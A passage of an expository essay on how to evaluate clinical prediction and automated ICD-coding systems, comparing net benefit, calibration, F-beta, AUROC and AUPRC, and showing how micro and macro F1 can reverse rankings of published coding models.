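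A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Researchers usually draw it by applying each threshold to the system's probabilities, so the counts of true and false positives change along the curve. The table keeps the counts fixed, which suits an alert whose settings the hospital can't change.

The break-even point is uncertain because it rests on only ten cases. If System B's true miss rate were 44.5%, the top of its confidence interval, it would raise about 8.6 extra false alarms for each extra clot it caught, and the break-even threshold would fall to about 10%. A hospital needs to know how uncertain the estimate is to decide whether to choose a system now or test on more patients first. Van Calster and colleagues still leave confidence intervals for net benefit out of their general advice, because some decision theorists hold that a hospital should simply choose the option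 with the highest expected value.

Van Calster and colleagues also object to setting a minimum recall, such as 90%, which amounts to setting a maximum miss rate. The threshold needed to reach that recall depends on the system's specificity and on how common the disease is, so the hospital may accept far more false alarms than it meant to. The tracheostomy model that Luu and colleagues chose for its recall of at least 90% raised about nine false alarms for each correct one. That ratio may be acceptable, but meeting the recall target doesn't show that it is. A minimum recall still seems useful as a first filter if someone then checks how many false alarms the remaining systems raise.

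### Why the correct probabilities should score best

A small example illustrates properness. Suppose 300 patients fall into three equal groups, with true risks of 60%, 15% and 1%, and doctors want to act when the risk is 10% or higher. One system gives the correct probabilities. Another wrongly puts the middle group's risk at 5%.

| | Correct probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 76 | 75 | 60 |
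| False positives | 125 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 81.3% |
| F1 | 0.543 | 0.682 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.204 | 0.185 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The second system has much higher accuracy and F1, but it misses 15 more patients because it understates their risk. The doctors would accept nine false alarms for each case found, and finding those 15 patients adds fewer than six false alarms per patient, so the second system is worse by their standard. The correct system has the better net benefit and Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

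Van Calster and colleagues also found that higher accuracy can accompany lower net benefit, using 2,000 simulated datasets and a 10% threshold. The correct probabilities had an average accuracy of 40.8% and a net benefit of 0.231. A distorted version, which pushed risks below 50% towards zero and the others towards 100%, had an accuracy of 73.7% but a net benefit of only 0.096.

Anyone who judges by F1 would choose a threshold that suits F1, so a defender of F1 could blame the 10% threshold. But then the choice of measure would determine the threshold, instead of the doctors. If a system's probabilities are correct, its accuracy is highest, on average, when it flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, and its F1 is highest when it flags everyone whose risk is above half the best F1 it can reach. For example, a system that could reach an F1 of 0.80 would do so by ignoring everyone with a risk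 below 40%, even if the disease were meningitis. Van Calster and colleagues say that F1 is also safe if the threshold equals the prevalence, but this is only roughly true. In their simulation, half the best F1 was about 28%, which was hard to distinguish from the prevalence of 30%.

### The ovarian tumor case

In their main example, Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The test included 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumors for each one on a malignant tumor.

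At that threshold, ADNEX had 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Its accuracy was 0.79, its F1 was 0.82 and its net benefit was 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.428, so using the model was only slightly better than not using it. The model missed 20 cancers but spared 296 women an unnecessary operation. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, avoiding those 296 operations is worth about as much as finding 33 cancers. The difference in accuracy is much larger, at 0.79 for the model and 0.49 for operating on everyone.

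ADNEX also underestimated the risk, as 23% more patients had cancer than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by recalibration, which adjusts all the probabilities without changing how patients rank by risk.

| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
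| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Nearly every summary of right and wrong classifications got worse, although the probabilities were closer to the truth. The rates imply that missed cancers fell from 20 to 7 and false positives rose from 164 to 269. That is about eight extra operations on benign tumors for each extra cancer found, just under the limit of nine, so net benefit barely changed. The two versions are about equally useful at this threshold, but someone who compared their accuracy would think the correction had made the model much worse.

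### Why calibration matters

A threshold of 10% makes sense only if a predicted 10% means roughly a 10% risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that British doctors have used to predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a test on two million patients, the models ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. With a threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110. A hospital that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore select nearly twice as many men for treatment.

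The simplest check of calibration is whether the average predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the disease. A calibration plot is more detailed and shows whether the disease occurs in about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30%, and so on. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

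Calibration plots also need a lot of data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. At a prevalence of 1%, reaching 200 cases takes about 20,000 notes, so a study can't produce a reliable plot for most of the codes on a long list.

This check may matter more for language models than for most systems. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tested three models on eight diseases. Before recalibration, their probabilities had worse Brier scores than a baseline that used each disease's prevalence as the probability for every patient. Recalibration on separate data improved all three models.

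### F-beta and its moving exchange rate

People who like F1 but care more about missed cases often suggest a weighted version called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

The Fβ score gives missed cases more weight than false positives when β is above 1, and less when β is below 1. For pulmonary embolism, System A has an F2 of 0.119 and System B has 0.506, a much wider gap than with F1. With F0.5, System A is ahead, 0.278 to 0.218. The order changes at a β of about 0.62. A doctor can probably say whether she would scan six patients to find one clot, but it's hard to imagine how she could say whether a β of 0.62 is too high.

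Assel and Vickers show what can go wrong, using four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. Doctors in the example would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, so the threshold is 10%.

| Test | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.111 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.146 |
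| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.151 |

The test with the highest F1 misses 40% of the cancers and has the lowest net benefit. Its net benefit is the same as that of giving everyone a biopsy.

A larger β helps but doesn't fix the problem. F3 ranks the four tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%. At 12.5%, however, it ranks the extremely sensitive test above the sensitive one, even though switching to it would require about 11 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, more than the doctors would accept.

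This happens because F-beta doesn't weigh misses against false alarms at a fixed rate. An extra flag raises the score if its chance of being correct is more than F-beta/(1 + β²). This cutoff depends on the score itself, so it changes with the system and the prevalence. Under F2, an extra flag for pulmonary embolism needs more than a 2.4% chance of being correct to raise System A's score, and more than 10.1% to raise System B's. In the F3 example, the cutoff was about 7%. About 9% of the extra biopsies would find a cancer, so they would raise F3 even though that rate is too low for doctors who want 10%.

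F-beta also can't show when using no test is the best choice. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a cancer, and a test has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It would flag about 1,007 of 10,000 patients to find eight cancers. Doctors who want at least one cancer per 20 biopsies should ignore the test. Its net benefit shows this by being negative, but its F-beta is positive, as it is for any test that finds at least one cancer.

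In practice, few researchers adjust β. Assel and Vickers searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

### ROC and precision-recall curves for rare diseases

Researchers who don't want to choose one threshold often report a measure that covers all of them. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however common the disease is, and an AUPRC about equal to the disease's prevalence.

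Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare diseases. The usual reason, given by Liu and colleagues, is that the false-positive rate can stay low even when there are many false alarms. For example, if we treat System B's yes-or-no answers as a two-level score, its AUROC is 0.93 but its AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.17. The AUPRC better reflects how many of System B's flags are wrong. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* adopts AUPRC as a main measure partly for this reason.

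In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that a disease's rarity is a reason to prefer AUPRC over AUROC. When a model ranks a patient without the disease just above a patient who has it, correcting that mistake raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it is in the ranking, but raises AUPRC much more if it is near the top.

If ten of 1,000 patients have clots, moving one of them up one place, past a patient without a clot, adds about 0.0001 to AUROC anywhere in the ranking. The gain in average precision depends on the position. It is 0.05 if the first patient with a clot moves from second place to first, but about 0.000004 if the last one moves from 500th place to 499th.

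The right metric depends on how the system will be used. AUPRC suits a clinic that can follow up only the few patients ranked most likely to have the disease. When missed diagnoses are very harmful, the mistakes that matter most involve lower-ranked patients whom the system is about to overlook. AUPRC gives these mistakes the least weight, even if the disease is rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that researchers often recommend AUPRC for rare classes without a citation, or cite papers that don't make that argument.

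They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair. In simulations with two groups of patients, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, doing so mostly improved predictions for the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version, predictions for the lower-prevalence group got worse. The results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and clearer where prevalence differed a lot.

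Van Calster and colleagues prefer AUROC to AUPRC, but they say that no AUROC value proves a model useful. AUROC measures only ranking. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. The supporters of AUPRC are right that a model with an AUROC of 0.93 can still produce many false alarms. But a hospital that wants to know how many alerts will be wrong should look at precision at the threshold it plans to use, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC gives.

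### Whether the approach works for hundreds of diagnoses

Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that their review covers only models that predict a single yes-or-no outcome, though they expect many of the principles to hold for other kinds. Net benefit can also be used for multi-label prediction, since it can be calculated separately for each diagnosis.

Generative systems pose a bigger difficulty because they usually give no probabilities. Without probabilities, evaluators can't plot calibration or predicted risks, and they have no ranking from which to compute a meaningful AUROC. Of the four recommended items, only net benefit can still be calculated, because it needs only the counts and a harm ratio. However, a hospital couldn't adjust such a system to its own threshold, which is a good reason to prefer systems that give probabilities.

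Clinical coding raises a different objection, because no single treatment follows from a code. The same code may affect a bill, a disease registry and an automated care pathway, and an error does different harm in each. For billing alone, though, the harms of different errors can be weighed against each other. The 2007 competition on radiology reports included a score that penalized a wrong code three times as heavily as a missing one. Under that score, software should add a code only when it is at least 75% sure. The sensible threshold for raising an alarm about a dangerous clot might be 5%. A system tuned for billing could therefore work very badly as a clot alarm, even if its probabilities were perfect.

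The most serious practical problem is getting the ratios. Flores and colleagues note that, when each case has exactly one label, every mistake of one label for another can have its own penalty. For 1,157 diagnoses, that is more than 1.3 million penalties. Multi-label prediction needs only one ratio per diagnosis if the harms add up, but 1,157 is still far too many to settle one by one. Doctors disagree even about a single disease. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 and 1.5 false positives per cancer.

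*Cite What You Explore* applies the same three thresholds to all eight diseases, chosen to lie below, near and above their average prevalence, and then averages the net benefits. This simplifies the calculation but loses most of the point of net benefit, which is to set the threshold according to the consequences of errors. At all three thresholds, the models did better than reviewing every patient. At the highest threshold, though, reviewing everyone has a negative average net benefit, so flagging nobody is the harder strategy to beat.

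A better compromise would be to sort the diagnoses into a few groups by what happens after the system flags them, and ask clinicians for a range of thresholds for each group. If one system has the higher net benefit over the whole range, clinicians don't need to agree on an exact threshold. System B has a higher net benefit than System A at every threshold below 17%, so doctors who disagree about whether 2% or 10% is right for pulmonary embolism would still choose System B.

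The choice is harder when the curves cross inside the range. Flores and colleagues complain that researchers who use decision curves have avoided averaging over them, and propose a score that averages the loss from errors over a chosen range of conditions. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) offers a similar summary over a range of decisions to complement the decision curve. Any such average depends on the weight given to each threshold, so a study should still show the curve.

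Net benefit seems more useful for judging models than for training them. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) trained models directly on a smoothed version of net benefit and found no consistent or substantial improvement over ordinary training. The gains were clearest for logistic regression, the simplest model tested. The overall result fits the theory, since a model with accurate probabilities should do well at any threshold.

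Some supporters of other measures now also call for evaluating the decisions a system supports. Giuseppe Jurman, who joined Davide Chicco in arguing for the Matthews correlation coefficient, recommended clinically meaningful thresholds, calibration and analyses of decision utility in a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza and Jurman, 2026).

### Metrics Reloaded and the choice of measure by task

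The main alternative to a fixed core set of measures is to let each task determine its own. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, developed this approach for medical images by consulting a large group of experts in several structured rounds. A researcher first decides what kind of problem it is, such as classifying a whole image or finding objects in it. The researcher then fills in a "problem fingerprint", which records what matters to the users, how common each class is and what the algorithm outputs. From the fingerprint, the researcher follows a decision tree to a set of suitable measures, with warnings about known pitfalls. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, argue that nobody can tell whether a new method is usable unless the testing fits the clinical task.

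Van Calster and four of his co-authors also helped to write *Metrics Reloaded*, and both groups say that the choice of measure should start from the medical purpose. They differ on how much freedom that leaves. Van Calster and colleagues would rule out F1 for any model that supports a medical decision, but they make no claim about tasks where true negatives are poorly defined, such as finding lesions in a scan, which has no natural number of lesion-free places.

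Coding from a long list falls somewhere in between. Each of the tens of thousands of codes that a patient doesn't have counts as a true negative, but almost none of them was a plausible choice. Someone following the *Metrics Reloaded* approach could reasonably use micro F1 for software that suggests billing codes to a human coder, and recall at k for a ranked list. The case for net benefit is much stronger for a pulmonary embolism alarm, because the alarm leads to a definite decision about a patient.

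## Whether the choice of average changes which system looks best

In the running example, System A has the higher micro F1 and System B has the higher macro F1. Published results contain many reversals like this, some large and others too small to trust.

All three averages combine the same per-diagnosis F1 scores and differ only in the weights. Macro F1 gives every diagnosis a weight of 1, and weighted F1 uses its support. Micro F1 turns out to use support plus the number of notes the system flags. (F1 for one diagnosis is 2TP divided by exactly that sum, so multiplying the two gives 2TP, and adding these up gives the pooled formula.)

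System B's extra flags therefore pull its micro F1 down by raising the weight of pulmonary embolism, its weakest diagnosis, to 3.6% of that average, compared with 0.8% for System A.

The gap between weighted and macro F1 also has an exact formula:

weighted F1 − macro F1 = r × (SD of support / mean support) × SD of F1

Here r is the correlation between a diagnosis's support and its F1, and SD is the standard deviation across diagnoses. For System A, the gap between the two averages (0.843 and 0.642) is 0.77 × 0.93 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The gap is large when a system does better on common diagnoses, some diagnoses are far more common than others, and the scores vary a lot. If any of the three terms is near zero, the two averages nearly agree. The formula also works for micro F1, with support plus flags in place of support.

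### How a correction doubled macro F1

In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) retrained the leading coding models under identical conditions. They found that earlier studies had calculated macro F1 "sub-optimally", and correcting the calculation doubled the macro F1 scores.

Codes that never occur in the test notes caused the problem. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the whole code list. *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) reports that 54% of the codes on its full list had no true cases in the test notes. If each of those codes counts as 0, even a perfect system gets a macro F1 of only 46%. Leaving them out multiplies every score by 1/0.46, or about 2.2,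 which is consistent with the doubling.

The multiplier is the same for every system tested on the same notes, so the mistake doesn't change their order, but it makes scores from different studies impossible to compare. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*, a leaderboard of published results, lists a micro F1 of 58.5 and a macro F1 of 21.1 for the classifier PLM-ICD in the study by Edin and colleagues. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10 1*, which covers a different benchmark built from the same hospital's ICD-10 codes, lists a micro F1 of 56.95 and a macro F1 of 4.90 for a model of the same type. The micro scores are less than two points apart, but one macro score is more than four times the other. Differences in training may explain some of this, but most of it probably comes from which codes each study averaged over, because very rare codes hardly affect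 micro F1.

Researchers have handled absent codes in different ways. The 2018 study that counted them omits macro F1 for the full list. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) averages over the codes that appear in the test notes, which is the better choice if the study also reports how many there are. *Medical Code Prediction from Discharge Summary* (2021) has a separate problem, because its text describes macro F1 as the average of per-class scores, but its equations use the other formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

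### How one model can score both 99% and 1%

The results for PLM-ICD on the older ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-IV show how far apart the measures can be. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9* gives these figures from the 2023 study, alongside those for Bi-GRU, a simpler neural network:

| Measure | PLM-ICD | Bi-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all codes pooled | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| AUROC, averaged over codes | 97.2% | 93.8% |
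| Micro F1 | 62.6% | 55.5% |
| Macro F1 | 29.8% | 16.6% |
| Exact match | 1.0% | 0.7% |

AUROC is high because nearly all the codes on the list are obviously wrong for any given patient, and the system can easily rank the right codes above those. Even so, on a list of 5,000 codes, a pooled AUROC of 99.4% would mean that about 30 wrong codes per note score higher than a typical right one. A patient may have only ten or fifteen right codes, so the system can't flag all of them without also flagging many wrong ones.

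Macro F1 is lower than micro F1 because the system does worse on rare codes, and most codes are rare. Exact match is lower still. If a patient has ten codes and the system has a 63% chance of finding each one independently, it finds all ten only about 1% of the time, before counting any false flags.

The figures in the PLM-ICD column are all correct, but a developer could use them to advertise the same model as either 99% or 30% accurate. The models also differ much less on AUROC than on macro F1. Bi-GRU is only 0.6 points behind PLM-ICD on pooled AUROC, but its macro F1 is little more than half as high.

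### Published comparisons in which the order changes

PLM-ICD beats Bi-GRU on every measure, so the choice of average doesn't matter there. It does matter for the pairs in the next table, which come from the 2023 study, the admission-note study by Frick and colleagues, and two other papers. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system that imitates how human coders work, and *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for language models to write out codes. Each bracket gives micro F1 and then macro F1, out of 100. A name such as "0.6B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

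| Source | Ahead on micro F1 | Ahead on macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | S-Proto (29.8, 4.5) | BioClinical ModernBERT (26.4, 8.2) |
| Frick and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, trained with reasoning (43.6, 10.4) | Qwen3-8B, trained with reasoning (39.8, 13.0) |
| Frick and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained without reasoning (44.1, 11.3) | Qwen3-8B, trained with reasoning (39.8, 13.0) |
| Frick and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, trained with reasoning (50.7, 20.9) | GatorTronS (29.3, 25.5) |
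| Motzfeldt and colleagues | PLM-ICD (48, 25) | Code Like Humans, large (43, 28) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B (50.15, 5.64) | Gemma3-1B (49.16, 6.26) |
| Edin and colleagues, as listed by HyperAI | LAAT (57.9, 20.3) | MultiResCNN (56.9, 21.1) |

S-Proto does better than BioClinical ModernBERT on the common codes and worse on the rest. This reversal is among the most convincing. Both models are classifiers, and Frick and colleagues trained each one three times on the same admissions. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.8 points, much less than the gaps between the models.

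The result for the two Qwen3 models trained with reasoning is uncertain because micro F1 doesn't clearly separate them. The larger model averaged 39.8 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and one run reached 43.5, practically the same as the smaller model's 43.6 from a single run. On macro F1, even the larger model's worst run (11.6) beat the smaller model (10.4), so the larger model is probably better on less common codes.

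A breakdown by code frequency supports this reading. In one run of each model, average F1 on the 153 most common codes was 31.6 for the small model and 32.4 for the larger one. The scores were 9.4 and 15.3 on the 349 codes of medium frequency, and 0.6 and 3.6 on the 328 rarest. The common codes account for less than 0.2 points of the almost four-point gap in macro F1.

Comparing training with and without written-out reasoning is fairer, because the 8B model learned from the same cases and correct codes both times, with three runs of each. The lowest macro F1 with reasoning (11.6) was higher than the highest without it (11.4), but micro F1 averaged about four points lower with reasoning. A developer who looked at only one of these scores would have kept or dropped the reasoning depending on which one they chose.

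#### When one system flags far more codes

The widest reversal in the table is between Qwen3-32B and GatorTronS, a classifier that Grundmann and colleagues had trained on 50 to 80 times as many admissions. GatorTronS predicts 33.6 codes per admission, about three times as many as Qwen3-32B. The average admission has about 12 recorded codes, so the micro F1 scores imply that GatorTronS gets nearly seven right and Qwen3-32B nearly six. GatorTronS therefore predicts about one more correct code per admission than Qwen3-32B and more than 20 additional wrong ones.

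Macro F1 can still be higher for GatorTronS if most of its wrong flags fall on a few codes, because a wrong flag lowers the score only for the code that receives it. Micro F1 falls sharply because it counts every wrong flag equally. A billing department would probably prefer Qwen3-32B, since somebody has to delete the wrong codes. A hospital looking for rare diseases might prefer GatorTronS, but it would first need to check the miss rates for those diseases, because a higher average doesn't guarantee that those rates improved.

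Another classifier based on PubMedBERT, in the study by Frick and colleagues, is a more extreme case. In one of its three training runs, recall was 96.6% and precision was 2.7%. If those rates pool all the codes, the model flagged more than 400 codes for a patient with 12, and its F1 was only about 5. The average micro F1 over the three runs was 16.2, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A reader who saw only the average would think the model was mediocre, when one run had failed and the other two were much better. Results from each run should be available when the spread is this large.

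#### Small reversals

Code Like Humans finds passages in the notes that might justify a code, looks up the terms in the ICD's alphabetical index, checks the coding rules and then chooses the final codes. PLM-ICD instead learns from past notes and their codes. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that PLM-ICD was trained on notes from the same hospital as the test notes, which helps it with the codes that hospital uses most. They attribute the higher macro F1 of their system, Code Like Humans, to better results on rare codes.

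That is plausible, but the lead is only three points, and the test set has only around four annotations per code (about 4,000 annotations across roughly 1,000 codes), so a few lucky predictions could move macro F1 noticeably. The gain also may not have come from the rarest codes, because macro F1 gives codes of middling frequency the same weight.

Cheng and colleagues give better evidence for a much smaller reversal. On the MIMIC-III notes, Qwen3-0.6B led Gemma3-1B by about one point on micro F1 but trailed it by 0.6 points on macro F1. Over five training runs of each model, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap on either measure, so the reversal seems to be real for this dataset. It didn't recur on MIMIC-IV, where Qwen3-0.6B led on both averages.

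LAAT and MultiResCNN are each ahead by a point or less, and the leaderboard has no confidence intervals, so it is safer to treat them as tied.

### When both averages give the same answer

*Beyond ICD Codes* tests whether language models do better when they write special identifiers instead of ordinary ICD codes, and the answer is the same on micro and macro F1. Codes with related meanings get identifiers that begin the same way. For example, the identifiers for acute systolic and acute diastolic heart failure share the first two parts and differ in the third. Cheng and colleagues tried this with four models on two datasets, and both averages rose in all eight comparisons.

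The averages do disagree about how good the resulting systems are. With the new identifiers, micro F1 was between 53 and 60, while macro F1 was between 7 and 12. Results for Qwen3-0.6B on MIMIC-IV show the reason:

| Times the code appears in training | Number of codes | F1, pooled within the group |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 63.2 |
| 101–500 | 887 | 41.7 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 29.1 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 19.0 |
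| 1–10 | 11,279 | 4.2 |

About 70% of the codes are in the last row, so they count for most of macro F1. The new identifiers raised the score for that group by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.1 points for codes that appear 101 to 500 times. Readers who saw only the rise in macro F1 could think the method had mostly solved the problem of rare codes, when it had barely helped with the rarest.

Grundmann and colleagues compared classifiers with generative models, using macro F1 as a main measure and requiring every system to list 20 diagnoses. On the hospital-wide records, the best classifier, GatorTronS, scored 18.5. The best generative model scored 13.1 without examples and 17.6 when given five similar patients as examples, which put it below GatorTronS but above another classifier, BioMedBERT, at 14.6.

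A third classifier, M2, had the lowest macro F1 of all 15 systems in the test without examples, at 4.5. But it ranked third for how often its list included the patient's main diagnosis, at 60.8%, compared with 54.1% for the best of the 12 generative models. This is probably because main diagnoses are often common ones, while macro F1 depends heavily on rare codes. The generative models also had higher recall than the classifiers on the rarest third of codes, although the best classifiers were ahead overall.

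Macro F1 and main-diagnosis accuracy can move in opposite directions even for a single model. When Grundmann and colleagues gave each code its own decision threshold, the macro F1 of GatorTronS rose from 18.5 to 26.0, but its main-diagnosis accuracy fell from 80.9% to 65.2%.

### A classifier whose averages nearly agree

*Automated ICD-10–Anchored Classification of Primary Care Text Data* (2026) describes a Swiss classifier for short notes by general practitioners. It has 47 classes (48 according to the abstract), and its F1 is 0.85 micro, 0.86 macro and 0.84 weighted. Anyone comparing it with another system would get nearly the same figure for it from any of the three averages.

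F1 ranged from 0.52 for congenital malformations to 1.0 for vitamin D deficiency, and class size ranged from 97 notes for dementia to 8,226 for a broad group of factors that affect health and contact with health services. The averages still agree because the common classes didn't score higher than the rare ones. In the formula for the gap, r must be close to zero and slightly negative, since weighted F1 is lower than macro F1.

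How the researchers built the dataset helps explain this. They merged many of the original 105 categories into broader groups, so few classes were very rare. They also removed 14,316 notes that belonged only to the most common class. The notes are easy to read, with a median length of 15 tokens (roughly words) and an average of 1.27 classes each. A rare class such as dementia often has an obvious keyword, while some more general classes, such as "unclear diagnosis", are vague.

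The number of training examples probably matters most. According to Motzfeldt and colleagues, the 2023 replication study found that F1 for a code rises with the number of training examples up to about 100, then levels off. The smallest class in the Swiss data had about 68 training notes, so nearly every class was close to the point where more examples stop helping, and frequency no longer predicted the score. On a full ICD list, thousands of codes have fewer than ten examples.

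Even when the averages agree, a system may predict some classes unreliably. The class with an F1 of 0.52 makes up only about 2% of macro F1, and less of the other averages if it is rare. A clinic interested in congenital malformations would still need the error rates for that class.

### The average can affect which version gets built

The choice of average influences which version of a system developers keep, before anyone compares it with a competitor. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on a separate set of notes. Cheng and colleagues kept the version with the highest micro F1, while Frick and colleagues used macro F1.

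Frick and colleagues trained several models, including one with 14 billion parameters. Between the first and third pass through the training data, that model's macro F1 on the codes rose by nearly six points, but the share of its ranked diagnosis lists that a computer could read fell from 100% to 82.9%. The researchers kept the later version because they selected by macro F1. A hospital that mainly wanted the ranked lists would have been better off with an earlier version.

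Studies should state which score they used to select a model. If one system was tuned for micro F1 and another for macro F1, each has an advantage on the score it was tuned for, so the comparison partly reflects the tuning.

### The list of codes can change the order too

Two systems can also change order on the same average when scoring uses more detailed codes. Frick and colleagues normally score only the first three characters of each code. Scored this way, their 32B model had a macro F1 of 20.9 when trained with reasoning and 16.6 without it. With complete codes, the scores were 3.5 and 5.4, so the model trained without reasoning was ahead.

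The researchers trace part of this to the training data. When the model that wrote the reasoning chose the right three-character category, they kept its full code as the training answer, even if the hospital had recorded a different one. For example, the training answer could be E11.65, one kind of type 2 diabetes, when the hospital had recorded E11.9. The model trained without reasoning learned from the hospital's codes. The three-character result is still informative, but it doesn't show which model would be better for billing, where the last digits matter.

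The study discards wrong codes that are absent from the test labels. Counting them lowers macro F1 by up to 3.1 points, which could also reverse some rankings. The drop is largest for the bigger models that had no extra training. The comparisons between training with and without reasoning keep their order, though the gaps range from 1.5 to 6.0 points instead of 2.5 to 6.5. Other comparisons may be less stable. For example, Llama-3.3-70B, which had no extra training, leads the small trained Qwen3 model by only 1.4 points on macro F1 (11.8 to 10.4), so a three-point change could reverse their order.

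Longer lists of possible codes also tend to lower macro F1 more than micro F1. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested one version of their system with about 1,000 codes and then with the full list of about 70,000. Micro F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32, while macro F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

### Tests on the 50 most common codes

Many studies avoid these problems by testing only the 50 most common codes. Each of these codes has enough cases to score, which is why the 2018 study that left out macro F1 for the full list reported it for the top 50. A short list also fits easily into a language model's instructions. Motzfeldt and colleagues used 50 codes for one experiment because the model they were training couldn't accept more.

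Such a test can still expose a weak system. In that experiment, a small Llama model that generated codes as text had a micro F1 of 0.40 and a macro F1 of 0.24. After the researchers replaced its text output with a component that scores each code separately, it reached 0.71 and 0.65, almost the same as PLM-ICD's 0.71 and 0.66. Testing on 50 codes may be enough to check quickly whether a new design works at all.

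But the test leaves out the codes on which systems differ most. PLM-ICD's two averages are only five points apart on the 50 common codes of MIMIC-III, compared with nearly 33 points on the much longer ICD-9 list of MIMIC-IV. The length of the list is the obvious explanation, though the datasets also differ. All 50 codes have many training examples, so the two averages are close for much the same reason as in the Swiss study.

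HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* (2026) reports that one system had a micro F1 of 0.709 on 50 codes and 0.527 on the full list of 15,761. On the full list, the system beat the strongest simpler system by 0.044 on micro F1 and by 0.157 on macro F1, which suggests that most of its advantage was on less common codes. A test on 50 codes could have missed most of that advantage.

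Motzfeldt and colleagues object that testing on only the top 50 codes simplifies the task too much to reflect what coders need.

In the running example, a test limited to the three most common diagnoses would give Systems A and B identical results, with a micro F1 of 0.852 and a macro F1 of 0.800. It would not show the only difference between them, which is that one misses nine of ten pulmonary embolisms and the other misses one.

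## Whether recorded diagnosis codes can show what a system missed

The running example assumes that every reference label is right, so the scorer knows exactly which ten patients have a pulmonary embolism. In most published tests, the only evidence of a disease is a code that a hospital entered for billing. When the coder leaves out a disease that the patient has, a system that correctly flags it is given a false positive. If the system misses the disease too, the case counts as a true negative, so the results don't show the miss.

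### What a code records

American coders currently follow the CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026). Apart from the main diagnosis, they report a condition only if it affected the stay, for example because it needed tests, treatment, extra nursing or more days in hospital. They leave out old illnesses with no bearing on the stay, and abnormal test results unless a clinician has noted that they matter. A discharge summary can therefore mention a healed ulcer or a low sodium level that correctly has no code, and a system that flags it gets a false positive.

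The rules also treat uncertain diagnoses differently in hospital and outpatient settings. If a doctor discharges a hospital patient with "probable pneumonia", the coder must code pneumonia as if it were certain, but must not do so if the doctor writes the same words after an outpatient visit. The same words therefore produce a positive label in a dataset of hospital stays and a negative label in a dataset of outpatient visits.

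Some codes combine diseases, and coders presume that certain conditions are linked even if no doctor connected them. A patient with high blood pressure and heart failure therefore normally gets a code for hypertensive heart disease instead of the one for ordinary hypertension. A system that flags ordinary hypertension in this patient is wrong under the coding rules, even though the patient does have high blood pressure.

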